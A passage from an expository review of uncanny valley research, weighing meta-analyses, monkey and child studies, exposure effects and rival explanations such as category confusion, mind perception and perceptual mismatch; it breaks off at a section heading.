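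The 2022 average also includes studies whose materials do not fall on a scale from robot to human. Studies that distorted facial features had an average effect of 1.46, and those that used animals had one of 1.94. A photograph of a person with hugely enlarged eyes is unpleasant, but it is hard to say how humanlike it is. Diel and colleagues accept this and suggest that departure from what is normal explains the reactions better than human-likeness does. In 2015, Kätsyri and colleagues had counted distorted faces separately, as tests of a possible cause of the valley, and the results supported that cause. So some of the evidence behind the large 2022 average would not have counted as evidence for the dip itself in the 2015 review.

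The two teams also disagree about how similar the two original images in a morph should be. Kätsyri and colleagues wanted them to be similar, because blending very different faces leaves ghostly outlines and blur, which are worst in the middle of the series, where the valley is supposed to be. They excluded one study that found a neat U-shaped curve, partly because two participants said they had judged the pictures by the morphing noise. Diel and colleagues advise against similar images because they worry that two similar faces cover too narrow a range of human-likeness. They point out that the studies that found no valley had typically blended a person with a matching avatar, while those that found one had blended people with robots, animals or cartoons.

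Both concerns are reasonable but hard to satisfy together. The more two faces differ, the wider the range of human likeness a morph between them covers, but the more artefacts it contains. Researchers following the 2015 standards would therefore tend to miss a real valley, while those following the 2022 standards would be more likely to mistake bad image editing for one. Using enough pictures of real robots avoids the problem.

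### The two sides of the valley

Suppose people rate their liking for a plain robot at 3 out of 7, an android at 4 and a real person at 6. They prefer the person to the android, but there is no valley, because liking rises steadily with human likeness. There would be a valley only if the plain robot also scored higher than the android.

Diel and colleagues separated these comparisons where they could:

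| Comparison | Number of effects | Average *g* | What a steady rise would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real person, or the most human figure, against the near-human one | 71 | 1.34 | positive |
| A plainer figure against the near-human one | 85 | 0.64 | negative |
| All in one test | 93 | 0.98 | also a large effect |

The largest number in the table, 1.34, is what we would expect if people simply like humans best. The combined tests are no better at distinguishing a valley from a slope. Many of them used an *F* statistic, which is large whenever the averages differ, regardless of the pattern, so in the example with the robot, the android and the person, *F* could be very large without any dip.

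The 85 comparisons average 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.86, whereas a steady rise would predict a negative number. This average is the meta-analysis's best evidence for a dip, and it includes the two outliers that pointed the other way. It still needs some discount for publication bias. If it shrank by the same 28% as the overall average, it would be about 0.46, so a sensible summary of the paper is a moderate dip on average, rather than an effect of one standard deviation.

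The wording of the questions mattered too. Positive words such as "likeable" and "pleasant" produced the largest effects (1.69 on average) when androids were compared with real people, and the smallest when androids were compared with plainer machines. Diel and colleagues think that people favour anything human on such questions, so they rate an android higher for being lifelike even when it is creepy. Negative words such as "eerie" were better at separating androids from plainer machines. Diel and colleagues also note that people can have both kinds of feeling at once. For example, viewers may feel warmly towards the train conductor in the animated film *The Polar Express* while finding the animation uncanny.

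If this explanation is right, some studies that reported a steady rise in liking may have missed a rise in eeriness. But it also weakens the popular version of the claim, that people *like* near-human machines less, because a machine can be eerier than a less humanlike one and just as well liked.

### 131 ratings of robots

The other meta-analysis, *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* by Mara, Appel and Gnambs, measured reactions only with questions about liking. It collected studies that had used the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales for robots. One scale covers human-likeness and another likability, usually with scores from 1 to 5, so each robot's two averages give a point on Mori's graph. The meta-analysis accepted photographs and videos of real robots but excluded morphs, drawings and virtual characters. It included 131 ratings from 49 studies and 3,556 people.

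Participants met the robot in person in most of these studies. Diel and colleagues included only one paper with live encounters. The two meta-analyses therefore share little evidence, which is one reason they could reach different results without either being wrong.

Mara and colleagues fitted a curve with up to two bends, enough to show a first peak and a valley. Likability rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale, without falling. Human-likeness explained only about 5% of the variation in likability between samples, so other things about the robots and the studies mattered far more.

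The samples were small, with a median of 21 people, which is a serious weakness in the original experiments, many of which compared two versions of a robot. It matters less here because the team pooled each robot's average rating instead of the differences the experiments tested. Journals have less reason to select studies for high or low average ratings, and the team found no clear sign of publication bias in the likability scores. Each average was typically uncertain by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is too little to hide a deep valley across 131 ratings.

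The bigger problem was that hardly any robot scored high on human-likeness. The averages ran from 1.20 to 4.14, with a median of 2.61, and a third of the ratings were of a single model, the small plastic humanoid NAO. Only ten of the 131 scores were above 3.5. The top three all came from children rating Arash, a robot companion for children in hospital. Mara and colleagues found a curve of much the same shape when they left out the children's scores, but leaving them out means even less evidence at the upper end.

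### How a narrow range hides a dip

A made-up example shows why this matters. The table gives the true average liking for nine robots in two imaginary worlds, one with a valley and one without:

| Human-likeness | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking, with a valley | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Liking, without a valley | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

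Researchers who test only the first six robots will get the same data in both worlds, so adding participants or fitting a more flexible curve would not help them tell the worlds apart. In both, liking rises and then levels off, and its correlation with human-likeness is 0.97. With all nine robots, the correlation in the first world drops to 0.11 and the valley is obvious.

Mara and colleagues therefore concluded that their data could neither confirm nor reject the dip. That conclusion is right if the valley is near the human end, as Mori drew it, but less clearly so if the low point is about 38% of the way from mechanical to human, where the 182-face study put it. The median robot in the meta-analysis scored 40% of the way along the Godspeed scale, so the data should have shown a valley there.

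The summaries probably differ because the two scales are not comparable. The meta-analysis includes Geminoid-F, an android built to look like a woman, which got an average human-likeness score of only 3.13. The robot NAO scored 3.63 under some conditions in another study. Nobody would mistake NAO for a person, so people must have used the scale differently, perhaps judging a robot against other robots or against what they had seen in films. They may also have responded as much to what the robot did as to how it looked. Machines with similar middling scores in different studies can therefore be very different, which would blur any valley in the pooled data.

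The study with Geminoid-F also gives some evidence about the missing end of the range, because it compared the android with Robi, a toy-like humanoid. People rated the android as more humanlike than Robi (3.13 against 2.31) but liked it much less (3.05 against 4.11). If the ratings are treated as coming from separate groups, the difference in liking is a *d* of about 0.95, in the direction Mori predicted. One android and one toy cannot establish a curve, and Robi may be unusually charming, but the result shows that the Godspeed questions can detect a dislike of androids when a study includes one. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* used items from the same questionnaire and also found that liking was lowest for androids.

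### What the two papers support together

The two results are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Among the robots that laboratories mostly use, people slightly prefer those with more human features, up to a point. On average, people react worse to figures that look closer to human than to plainer ones, and the difference is larger when they are asked about eeriness. Neither paper establishes the degree of human likeness at which reactions are worst, or shows that every near-human design will have the problem. A decisive test would need dozens of physical robots, including many androids, which few laboratories could assemble.

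Newer summaries focus on virtual characters. *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) compared avatars of low, medium and high realism across 13 studies with 2,343 participants. It used a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons of two kinds of avatar with indirect comparisons made through a third. Highly realistic avatars were significantly more attractive than the other two kinds, and medium-realism avatars ranked as the eeriest.

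This looks like the same split between liking and eeriness, but the eeriness result is weak. It came from only five studies, and none of the differences between the three levels was significant, so the order could easily be due to chance. The high-realism group also combined everything from fairly lifelike to nearly perfect avatars, so averaging could have hidden a narrow dip just short of full human likeness.

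Another 2025 review, *The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents*, covered animated characters that converse with the user. It excluded pictures and videos because people might react differently when a character responds to them. The reviewers marked the presence of an uncanny valley as "not clear" for most of the 29 studies, and rated most of the studies as weak to moderate in quality. Their selection rules made a clear answer unlikely. A study qualified if it measured any one of human-likeness, attractiveness or uncanniness, and the reviewers left out characters that looked like machines, so there was often no plainer character to compare the humanlike ones with.

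Two recent meta-analyses of customer service have the opposite limitation. *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini, 2025) pooled 147 effects from 62 studies of service robots, and *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026) also covered software agents. Both compared machines with human staff. Customers may prefer human staff however humanlike the machine looks, so these comparisons cannot show whether liking dips when machines look almost human.

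## Does the reaction grow with movement, begin in infancy or fade with exposure?

Besides the dip in liking on Mori's curve, popular accounts of the uncanny valley often claim that movement makes the reaction stronger, that people are born with it, and that it wears off as they get used to humanlike machines. Mori himself made the claim about movement. The claim that the reaction is inborn relies heavily on an experiment with five monkeys. All three claims have less evidence than the dip in liking.

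### Movement

Mori expected movement to exaggerate his whole curve, so an android that moves should repel people more than the same android standing still. He also suggested that unnatural movement could make an otherwise acceptable figure uncanny. An experiment that compares smooth with jerky motion tests only the second idea.

Mara and colleagues note that researchers have rarely confirmed Mori's prediction about movement, citing Thompson and colleagues (2011) and Piwek and colleagues (2014). *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) reports that realistic motion made the virtual characters in Piwek's study more acceptable, especially those at the bottom of the valley. This is the opposite of what Mori predicted, although it doesn't show what clumsy animation would do. In the 2009 encounters with an android in Japan, realistic movement did not make students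 like the android less, but that study could have missed a modest effect.

Mara and colleagues also compared moving and static robots across the studies in their meta-analysis. People rated moving robots about a third of a point more humanlike on a five-point scale, but liked them no more or less than static ones. The curve relating liking to human-likeness did not differ significantly between moving and static robots, and the team concluded that the current data contradict Mori's prediction about movement.

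I would put it less strongly, because only 19 of the 131 ratings were of static robots. The people who coded the studies also often disagreed about whether a robot had moved (their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Misclassified robots would blur any difference between moving and static ones. A bigger problem is that the data contained hardly any very humanlike robots and showed no dip for movement to deepen.

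Two experiments with monkeys varied both movement and realism. Siebert, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions*, showed eight rhesus macaques monkey faces at five levels of realism, both still and moving. The monkeys looked less often at one of the five, a greyscale face, when it moved (*p* = 0.016). The team counts this as confirming Mori's prediction, but the usual correction for testing five faces would require a *p*-value below 0.01. Martini, Bognár and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic monkey body animation reveals an uncanny valley in macaque body perception*, used whole bodies and found no sign that movement changed the effect of realism (*p* = 0.55).

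The claim that the reaction grows with movement has therefore not yet been properly tested in people, and the evidence so far leans against it. A good test would show people the same robots, including many androids, both still and moving.

### Do monkeys have an uncanny valley?

If evolution gave people an aversion to near-human faces, perhaps as a way of avoiding disease, related species might also be averse to faces that almost look like their own. In 2009, Shawn Steckenfinger and Asif Ghazanfar of Princeton University showed five adult male long-tailed macaques photographs of real monkeys, a crude computer-made monkey head and a more realistic one. An eye tracker showed that the monkeys' gaze rested least on the more realistic computer-made head.

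The university's announcement, *Like humans, monkeys fall into the 'uncanny valley'* (Princeton University, 2009), described the monkeys as "unsettled" by such images, but the experiment measured where they looked, not how they felt. Discover's *Creepy Cyber-Monkeys Dwell in the Primate "Uncanny Valley"* reported that the researchers could not tell whether the realistic head repelled the monkeys or the other pictures interested them more. Signs such as sweating or tense facial muscles would have been better evidence of unease.

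Looking time is a poor measure of dislike because animals look at things for many reasons. Among the still pictures in Siebert and colleagues' study, the monkeys looked most at threatening faces, which they presumably didn't find pleasant. Boredom also reduces looking. In Martini and colleagues' study, six of the eight monkeys made fewer fixations as the trials went on.

Different measures of looking can give opposite results. Martini and colleagues found that monkeys made the fewest fixations on a grey, untextured body, but those fixations lasted longest on average. Viewing time was fixed, so a monkey that moved its eyes less often tended to rest them longer in each place. The number of fixations shows a valley, but their average length peaks at the same body, and it isn't obvious which measure reflects dislike.

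The avoidance can also be very slight. In the study by Siebert and colleagues, a typical monkey made about 4.5 fixations on the two faces it supposedly avoided, compared with 5.2 on a real monkey's face. It spent about 82% of each two-second clip looking at the avoided faces, compared with 86% for the real one.

Two more teams have looked for the effect: Wilson, Kade and colleagues (2020), in *Macaque Gaze Responses to the Primatar*, and Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022), in *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley*. All five studies compared artificial images with real ones.

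| Study | Monkeys | Artificial images | Where looking dipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar | 5 long-tailed macaques | a crude head and a realistic one | the realistic head |
| Wilson and colleagues | 6 long-tailed and 3 rhesus macaques | a crude head and a realistic one | no clear dip |
| Siebert and colleagues | 8 rhesus macaques | four heads, from a wireframe to one with fur | the greyscale and furless heads |
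| Carp and colleagues | 11 rhesus macaques | four versions of each face, all with hair and natural colour | no clear dip |
| Martini and colleagues | 8 rhesus macaques | four bodies, from a wireframe to one with fur | the grey body (number of fixations only) |

None of the four later studies found a dip at the most realistic artificial image on its main measures. The partly preregistered study by Carp and colleagues came closest. The monkeys looked less often at the eyes of the most realistic artificial face, but only when its expression was neutral, and they looked more often at the empty screen around the face. These were two results among many comparisons, and neither appeared in fixation duration.

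The null results are also inconclusive, because experiments with nine or eleven monkeys can miss small effects. Siebert and colleagues also object that Wilson's team showed rhesus macaques a head modelled on a different species. The type of picture seems to explain much of the disagreement. Carp and colleagues note that dips appeared in studies that included grey images but not in those that kept the colours natural. In the 2009 experiment, the crude head was grey with red pupils, so the monkeys may have looked at it out of curiosity. The realistic head had no hair, so it was more like the furless face that Siebert's monkeys avoided than the furry one they accepted.

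Martini and colleagues have the best statistical evidence for a valley. Their test required a significant fall followed by a significant rise, and they checked that simple image properties did not explain the result. But the low point was the second least realistic of the four artificial bodies. Siebert and colleagues conclude from a similar pattern that odd features, such as missing fur or colour, rather than high realism, put monkeys off, which seems the best reading of all five studies.

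The most direct evidence of unease comes from the facial expressions of three monkeys in Siebert's study, who reacted visibly to the videos. They smacked their lips, a friendly gesture, mostly at the real monkey and the most realistic artificial one, and bared their teeth in fear most often at the furless one. These expressions are better evidence of emotion than fixations are, but only three monkeys showed them. Even a reliable reaction in adult monkeys would not prove that the reaction was inborn, because adults have had years to learn what other monkeys look like.

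### Infants and children

Infants have had less time to learn, but most of the evidence about them also depends on where they look. Matsuda, Okamoto and colleagues (2012), in *Infants prefer the faces of strangers or mothers to morphed faces*, found that infants preferred to look at their mother's face or a stranger's rather than a blend of the two. The researchers called this an uncanny valley, but the study involved no robots or artificial characters. The infants may have found the blend confusing, or less interesting than a familiar face or an entirely new one.

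Siebert and colleagues cite an experiment closer to Mori's idea, in which 12-month-olds avoided an uncanny artificial face but six-month-olds did not. *Ethorobotics*, an article on relationships between people and robots, describes infant research that found the same pattern and the proposal that early experience with human faces produces the effect. If so, infants learn during their first year what a normal face looks like and then look less at faces that don't fit.

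Other researchers use looking time to find out what infants can tell apart. Matsuda, Ishiguro and Hiraki (2015) did this in *Infant discrimination of humanoid robots*, showing 42 infants aged 6 to 14 months a person, an android and another artificial figure. An infant who looks longer at one of two figures has noticed a difference between them, but the longer look doesn't show which one the infant likes.

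In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman questioned 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them at a natural history museum in Michigan. Each child watched a 16-second video of a robot called Kaspar moving its head. Half saw its humanlike face, and the others saw it from behind, with only wires and electronics visible. The children then said whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel weird or happy. Those who chose "creepy" or "weird" also said how much.

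Younger children found the two views about equally creepy, while older children found the front view creepier. Brink and colleagues conclude that the reaction emerges at about nine, as children form firmer ideas about what machines can think and feel. To check that young children understood the key words, they showed 20 three-year-olds an ordinary toy and a strange one and asked which was creepy or made them feel weird. The children picked the strange one 90% of the time, so the younger children's answers about the two views are unlikely to be a simple misunderstanding.

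The age of nine is much less certain than the general trend. The analysis assumed that the difference between the two views changed by the same amount every year. On a standardised scale, the estimated difference was −0.08 at age 4, 0.13 at 8, 0.18 at 9 and 0.55 at 16. It became statistically significant at 9, but the change from 8 to 9 was no larger than in any other year. The fitted line crosses zero at about five and a half, so a larger study could have found a significant difference in younger children.

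The study also used only one humanlike robot, and the view from behind had no face, so older children may just have found Kaspar's face creepy. In *The uncanny valley effect in typically developing children*, children chose between pictures that ranged from cartoon to human, some with enlarged eyes. Typically developing children's preference fell and then rose as the pictures became more realistic, but children with autism showed no such pattern. Preference also fell as the eyes grew larger, so unusual features again seem to be part of the explanation.

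Siebert and colleagues argue that a late start would not rule out an evolved reaction, since babies cannot walk at birth either. They are right, but this makes the claim harder to test, because an early reaction would support it while a late one would hardly count against it. The studies also measure different things, and an infant who looks away may not be having the same reaction as a teenager who calls a robot creepy. No one has yet properly tested the claim that people are born with an uncanny valley. The evidence fits at least as well with a reaction that people learn, starting with learning what faces normally look like.

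### Repeated meetings with a robot

Familiarity could plausibly make an android less creepy. Złotowski and colleagues cite interviews at an arts festival in which most visitors who had interacted with an android did not mention an uncanny feeling. But people who volunteer to talk to an android may not be easily unsettled, and nobody had measured the visitors' feelings beforehand.

Złotowski and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with repeated meetings. They analysed data from 58 Japanese students, each of whom met either Geminoid HI-2, an android copy of a man, or Robovie R2, a plainly mechanical robot with a head and hands. After watching a short video, each student made small talk with the robot and then had two job interviews with it, in which it was either encouraging or rather rude. The students rated the robot after the video and after each conversation.

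Average eeriness on a five-point scale fell from 3.25 after the first conversation to 3.11 after the third. The drop was about a quarter of a standard deviation and not quite significant after correction (*p* = 0.08). The android remained eerier than Robovie. Złotowski and colleagues attribute the drop to exposure, but the study had no group that filled in the same questionnaires without meeting the robot again. People may answer less strongly when questions are repeated.

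The team also used a reaction-time test to measure how closely people associated the robot with eeriness, and found no change. This is weak evidence that the feeling persisted, because the researchers standardised the times within each round to allow for people getting faster with practice. That could also have removed a real drop in this association if all the participants shared it.

Liking changed differently. Students liked Robovie more than the android after the first conversation (3.90 against 3.34), but not significantly more after the later ones. The gap seems to have narrowed largely because students came to like the rude Robovie less, rather than because they warmed to the android. Robovie averaged 4.15 when it was encouraging and 3.26 when it was rude, while the android's manners made no significant difference to its scores.

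The procedure took about an hour, so it is weak evidence of how people would react after living or working with an android for several weeks. The android was also unusual, because the researchers gave it a childlike voice and jerky movements to make it uncanny. The students rated it only slightly more humanlike than Robovie (2.47 against 2.17, *p* = 0.08). People might get used to an odd voice but not to a near-human face, or the other way round.

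Laboratory work on categories gives some indirect evidence that exposure matters. Burleigh and Schoenherr (2015), in *A reappraisal of the uncanny valley*, taught people to sort unfamiliar figures into new categories and found that how often individual examples appeared affected how eerie people rated them. Brink and colleagues suggest that the uncanny valley may one day disappear for children who grow up with humanlike robots, even if today's adults remain uneasy.

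The claim that the reaction fades with exposure is a reasonable guess, but it has not yet been properly tested. A useful study would follow people over weeks of contact with an android, include a comparison group that did not meet it, and check whether any change carried over to unfamiliar androids. Without that last check, a weaker reaction might only mean that people had got used to one particular machine.

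### Differences between countries

Several studies have included people from more than one country, but few of the results can be compared directly. Mara and colleagues found much the same curve after controlling for country and other features of the studies. However, 44% of their samples came from Germany and 11% from the United Kingdom, and different laboratories used different robots. Their analysis shows that differences between countries did not produce the overall curve, but the curve could still vary from country to country.

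The Finnish and American samples in the 2018 study by Palomäki's group are more useful because participants in both saw the same pictures. The Americans reacted more strongly to one set and the Finns more consistently to the other, so the study found no sign that people in either country are generally more sensitive to uncanny robots.

Results from Japan are also mixed. Students in the repeated-meeting experiment found the android eerier than the mechanical robot, but people in Japan in the 2007 picture study liked androids at least as much as real women. The studies used different machines and questions, and neither had a comparison group from another country, so they cannot show whether Japanese people react differently from people elsewhere or are fonder of robots, as is popularly believed.

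A proper comparison would show the same large set of robots to similar groups in each country. It would also check that the rating scales work the same way everywhere, because words such as "eerie" are hard to translate and people in some countries may avoid the ends of a scale. If people avoid the ends, their valley will look shallower even when their reactions are just as strong.

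## What causes the unease?

The dip in liking for robot faces and the reason for the dip are separate claims. If researchers disproved every current explanation tomorrow, the low ratings in the 182-face study would still need explaining. Three explanations are especially popular, and each makes a prediction that can fail:

- *Category confusion:* people should most dislike the faces they find hardest to classify as human or machine.
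- *Mind perception:* people should feel more uneasy about a machine the more they think it can feel, even if it doesn't look human.
- *Perceptual mismatch:* a face whose features differ in realism should be eerier than an equally humanlike face whose features match.

### Faces that are hard to classify

Category confusion is the oldest of the three explanations. In 1906 the German psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch traced uncanny feelings to doubt about whether something is alive or human. In later versions, the effort of deciding is itself unpleasant. Yamada and colleagues seemed to confirm this in 2013, when the morphs people liked least and were slowest to classify were those halfway between a photographed, a drawn and a stuffed-toy face. But MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, point out that one of those morphs had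 two noses, so people may have disliked it for that reason and not because it was hard to classify.

Mathur and colleagues tested the prediction on the 182 faces behind the curve described earlier. Between rating human-likeness and rating liking, the 358 participants sorted every face as quickly as they could by clicking a "robot" or "human" button on opposite sides of the screen. Software recorded the cursor's path. If a face looks both robotic and human, the cursor should waver or swing towards one button before going to the other. The main measures of confusion were the number of times the cursor changed horizontal direction, its greatest distance from a straight path, and the area between the straight path and its actual path.

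The boundary between the categories is the level of human-likeness at which half the participants click "human". It was at 42.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, or about 71% human, while the low point of liking was at −23.6, or about 38%. Participants almost always called the most disliked faces robots, and the faces they disagreed about most were, on average, not disliked. Earlier studies with morphs had put the boundary at 60–70% human, so its position is unlikely to be specific to these photographs.

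The team also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the effect was that of human-likeness on liking, and the intermediate step was confusion. To see how the method works, suppose exercise classes improve people's sleep, and a researcher suspects they do this by lowering stress. In the simplest version, the researcher estimates how much the classes lower stress, and how much sleep improves as stress falls among people who attended equally often. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, and the rest of the improvement is the direct effect.

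| Measure of confusion | Change in liking that passes through confusion (95% interval) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of direction | −0.6 points (−3.6 to 2.1) | −2% |
| Distance from a straight path | 0.9 (−5.9 to 13.0) | 3% |
| Area between the paths | 2.8 (−1.9 to 15.4) | 8% |
| Reaction time (secondary) | −5.0 (−12.1 to 10.0) | −16% |
| Peak speed (secondary) | 3.4 (−3.3 to 10.6) | 10% |

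Every direct effect was about 30 points or more. A negative share means confusion shifted liking in the opposite direction to the overall effect.

The percentages are less precise than they look. For the area between the paths, the interval around the 8% runs from −6% to 48%. The analysis compared a face of average human-likeness (−12.3) with a face half a standard deviation higher. Both are past the low point, so the comparison describes the climb out of the valley. Faces get closer to the boundary over that stretch, so the theory predicts that confusion should grow and lower liking. On the three main measures, the data are compatible with confusion lowering liking by at most about six points on a 200-point scale. Most of the remaining uncertainty covers the possibility that confusion made faces *more* likeable.

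The mouse measures also have problems. Two of the three main ones peaked at a human-likeness of 95.3, among faces that looked almost perfectly human. Two-thirds of the faces were robots, so participants may have moved towards the "robot" button by habit and had to turn back for real people. If so, the measures partly recorded that habit. Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing else affects both confusion and liking, and Mathur and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an influence of liking on the other judgements. The distance between the low point and the boundary is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the mouse paths or these assumptions.

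### Confusing robots and odd ones

*Understanding the Uncanny* tried to separate ambiguity from oddness and concluded that both put people off. Its 60 pictures fell into six groups of ten. Two groups showed plain robots and ordinary people. Two showed robots and people with unusual features; the robots had a humanlike head on a mechanical body, and the people had bionic limbs. The last two groups were meant to be ambiguous and showed androids and people wearing black contact lenses that covered the whole visible eye. Participants saw each picture for up to 12 seconds and could press a key to remove it sooner.

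| Pictures | Put in the wrong category | Rated unusualness | Rated eeriness | Removed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain robots | 0% | 2.37 | 2.50 | 30% |
| Humanlike head, mechanical body | 3% | 6.30 | 6.09 | 46% |
| Androids | 26% | 5.01 | 3.57 | 32% |
| Ordinary people | 0% | 1.22 | 1.26 | 37% |
| People with bionic limbs | 1% | 2.20 | 4.50 | 27% |
| People with black lenses | 14% | 6.49 | 6.05 | 48% |

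Among the robots, the results count against category confusion as the explanation for the unease. Participants mistook androids for people about a quarter of the time, yet found them only slightly eerier than plain robots and removed them about as often. They hardly ever misclassified the robots with mismatched heads and bodies, but found them by far the eeriest.

The case for ambiguity therefore depends largely on the people with black lenses. The researchers chose these lenses because films and television use them to show that a character isn't human. Participants still classified these people correctly 86% of the time, and rated them the most unusual of all six groups. The unease may have come from eyes that looked wrong rather than from ambiguity. The researchers acknowledge this and call for further work.

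Across the six averages, eeriness correlates at 0.84 with unusualness and only 0.24 with misclassification. Six points are too few for precise correlations, and participants rated each picture's unusualness shortly before its eeriness, which may have made the two ratings more similar. Even so, the pattern favors unusualness over misclassification as an explanation. It doesn't explain everything, though, because participants found pictures of people with bionic limbs fairly eerie but removed them less often than pictures of ordinary people. The reason they gave most often for continuing to look was interest.

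The same experiment also tested whether people who call robots eerie just dislike robots. None of the 48 correlations between people's answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to robots and their reactions to the pictures was significant. With 72 people, the study had a good chance of detecting only correlations above roughly 0.3, so a weak link is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely, at least for the attitudes in the questionnaire. Some of those concerned worries about society rather than appearance.

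Category confusion has thus failed as a general explanation of the dip. It may still add to the unease in particular cases, such as when someone first mistakes an android for a person.

### Machines that seem to feel

Perhaps a lifelike robot is unsettling because it seems to have feelings. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) distinguished two capacities that people perceive in minds. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear, and agency is the capacity to plan and exercise self-control. People are used to machines that act, but they don't expect machines to feel. According to Gray and Wegner, a humanlike face makes people uneasy because it suggests feelings and so conflicts with that expectation. By the same reasoning, a person without feelings should also be unsettling.

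In three experiments, visitors to subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

| What people saw or read | Participants | Average unease |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the robot Kaspar | 120 | 1.32 from behind, 1.77 with its face visible |
| A description of a supercomputer | 45 | 1.22 if ordinary, 1.36 if able to plan, 3.27 if able to feel |
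| A picture and description of a man | 44 | 1.88 if normal, 1.98 if unable to plan, 2.88 if unable to feel |

Only the first experiment is about a humanlike robot. It used the same two views of Kaspar that Brink and colleagues later showed to children. People who saw the face thought Kaspar slightly more capable of feeling pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30) but no more capable of planning. A mediation analysis suggested that seeing Kaspar as able to feel explained at least part of the extra unease.

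The unease was mild, averaging less than 2 out of 5 even for the humanlike view. As in the study with children, people may simply have disliked Kaspar's face. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching. Participants answered all the questions after the video, so their unease might have led them to ascribe more feelings to Kaspar. A mediation analysis gives the same result whichever came first.

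Gray and Wegner recognised that this experiment was correlational, and ran the second one to change the ascribed feelings directly. The difference between the ordinary computer and the one that could feel was very large (*d* of about 4.4), so chance is an implausible explanation even with about 15 people per group, but the cause is less certain. The description mentioned "hunger, fear and other emotions", and a frightened supercomputer may be disturbing in a way that a contented one would not be. The computer also didn't look human, so the result shows that people can find the *idea* of a feeling machine unsettling, but not that this idea occurs to them when they look at an android.

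Other researchers have since reproduced the link between ascribed feelings and eeriness, according to *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021). *Does mind perception explain the uncanny valley?* (MacDorman, 2024) challenged the explanation, using a new experiment and a meta-regression, an analysis of which features of earlier experiments go with larger effects. People who ascribed more sentience to robots did not find them eerier, whereas Gray and Wegner had found that people who ascribed more feelings to the robot Kaspar were also more uneasy.

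MacDorman's result is a serious problem for the theory, but a comparison between people cannot settle the matter alone. People who readily see feelings in robots may also like robots more, which could hide a real effect. MacDorman has also long argued for the rival explanation, perceptual mismatch, and is an author of two of the main studies that support it or compare it with others. This is not a reason to dismiss the result, but it makes a replication by another team more valuable.

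For the theory to explain the dip, a humanlike look must lead people to ascribe feelings to a robot, and ascribing feelings to it must make them uneasy. Gray and Wegner's evidence for the first step comes from one robot, and for the second mainly from a computer without a face. They called for tests with a greater variety of humanlike robots. They also thought that several causes were probably at work, partly because monkeys seemed to have an uncanny valley too, although later studies have made that evidence much weaker. The claim therefore holds up in a narrower form, which is that telling people a machine can feel often unsettles them. It is doubtful that this explains their reaction to a robot's face. A good test would show everyone the same android and vary only what they read about its feelings.

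### Features that don't match

Perceptual mismatch is different from ambiguity, and a face can have either without the other. If every feature of a face is halfway between a computer model and a photograph, people may be unsure what it is even though its features match. A steel robot with lifelike human eyes is obviously a robot, but its parts don't match. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay add that ambiguity can come from missing information, as when something is half hidden in the dark, while mismatch requires conflicting cues. They suggest that the human features lead the brain to expect a human, and that the nonhuman features violate this expectation before the viewer has consciously thought about it.

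The 548 participants in their experiments classified and rated people, animals and objects in images that ranged from a computer model to its real counterpart. In one series, all the features became more realistic together. In two others, one set of features became more realistic as the other became less so. For human faces, one set was the eyes, eyelashes and mouth, and the other was the skin, nose and eyebrows, so a face could have photographic eyes in computer-made skin. Because each model copied a particular original, the team could blend the two without the ghostly outlines that spoil many morphs.

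Mismatched features made people and animals look eerier and colder, but had no such effect on objects. The images that were hardest to classify were neither the eeriest nor the coldest. This counts against category confusion, using different pictures and a different method from the mouse-tracking study.

The effect of mismatch was small, however. Diel and MacDorman report that, in this research, making a whole face half as realistic raised eeriness by a *d* of 0.72, while reducing the realism of the eyes and mouth alone by the same average amount raised it by 0.26. The comparison isn't quite even, since the first change affects more of the face. Still, if mismatch were the main cause, the face with clashing features should have been eerier.

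MacDorman and Chattopadhyay argue that some features, such as eyes, are harder to model than others, so a computer-made face contains mismatches even when nobody intends them. That may well be true, but they also hold that any android or animated character that people can recognise as artificial is inherently mismatched. By that definition, almost every eerie artificial face fits the mismatch theory, and it is hard to say what result would count against it. Testing the theory requires a measure of mismatch that doesn't depend on how eerie the face is. For example, one group could rate the realism of each feature, and another could rate the eeriness of the whole face.

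Mathur and colleagues suggest using their public set of 182 faces to test whether mismatch predicts dislike among faces that look equally human overall. The idea is plausible because their low point falls among mechanical faces with some human features, which would be expected to have many mismatches. The robots with humanlike heads on mechanical bodies also fit this idea, although they had only one kind of mismatch. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay allow that an evolved tendency to avoid disease or other threats may also contribute to the unease.

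Kawabe and colleagues disputed MacDorman and Chattopadhyay's conclusions in a 2017 comment, arguing that people avoid things that don't fit any category they know, much as they might avoid strangers. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay rejected this in a reply. After the exchange, each side's explanation could still account for some eerie pictures. One way to choose between them is to test many theories on the same materials.

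### Nine theories and fifty pictures

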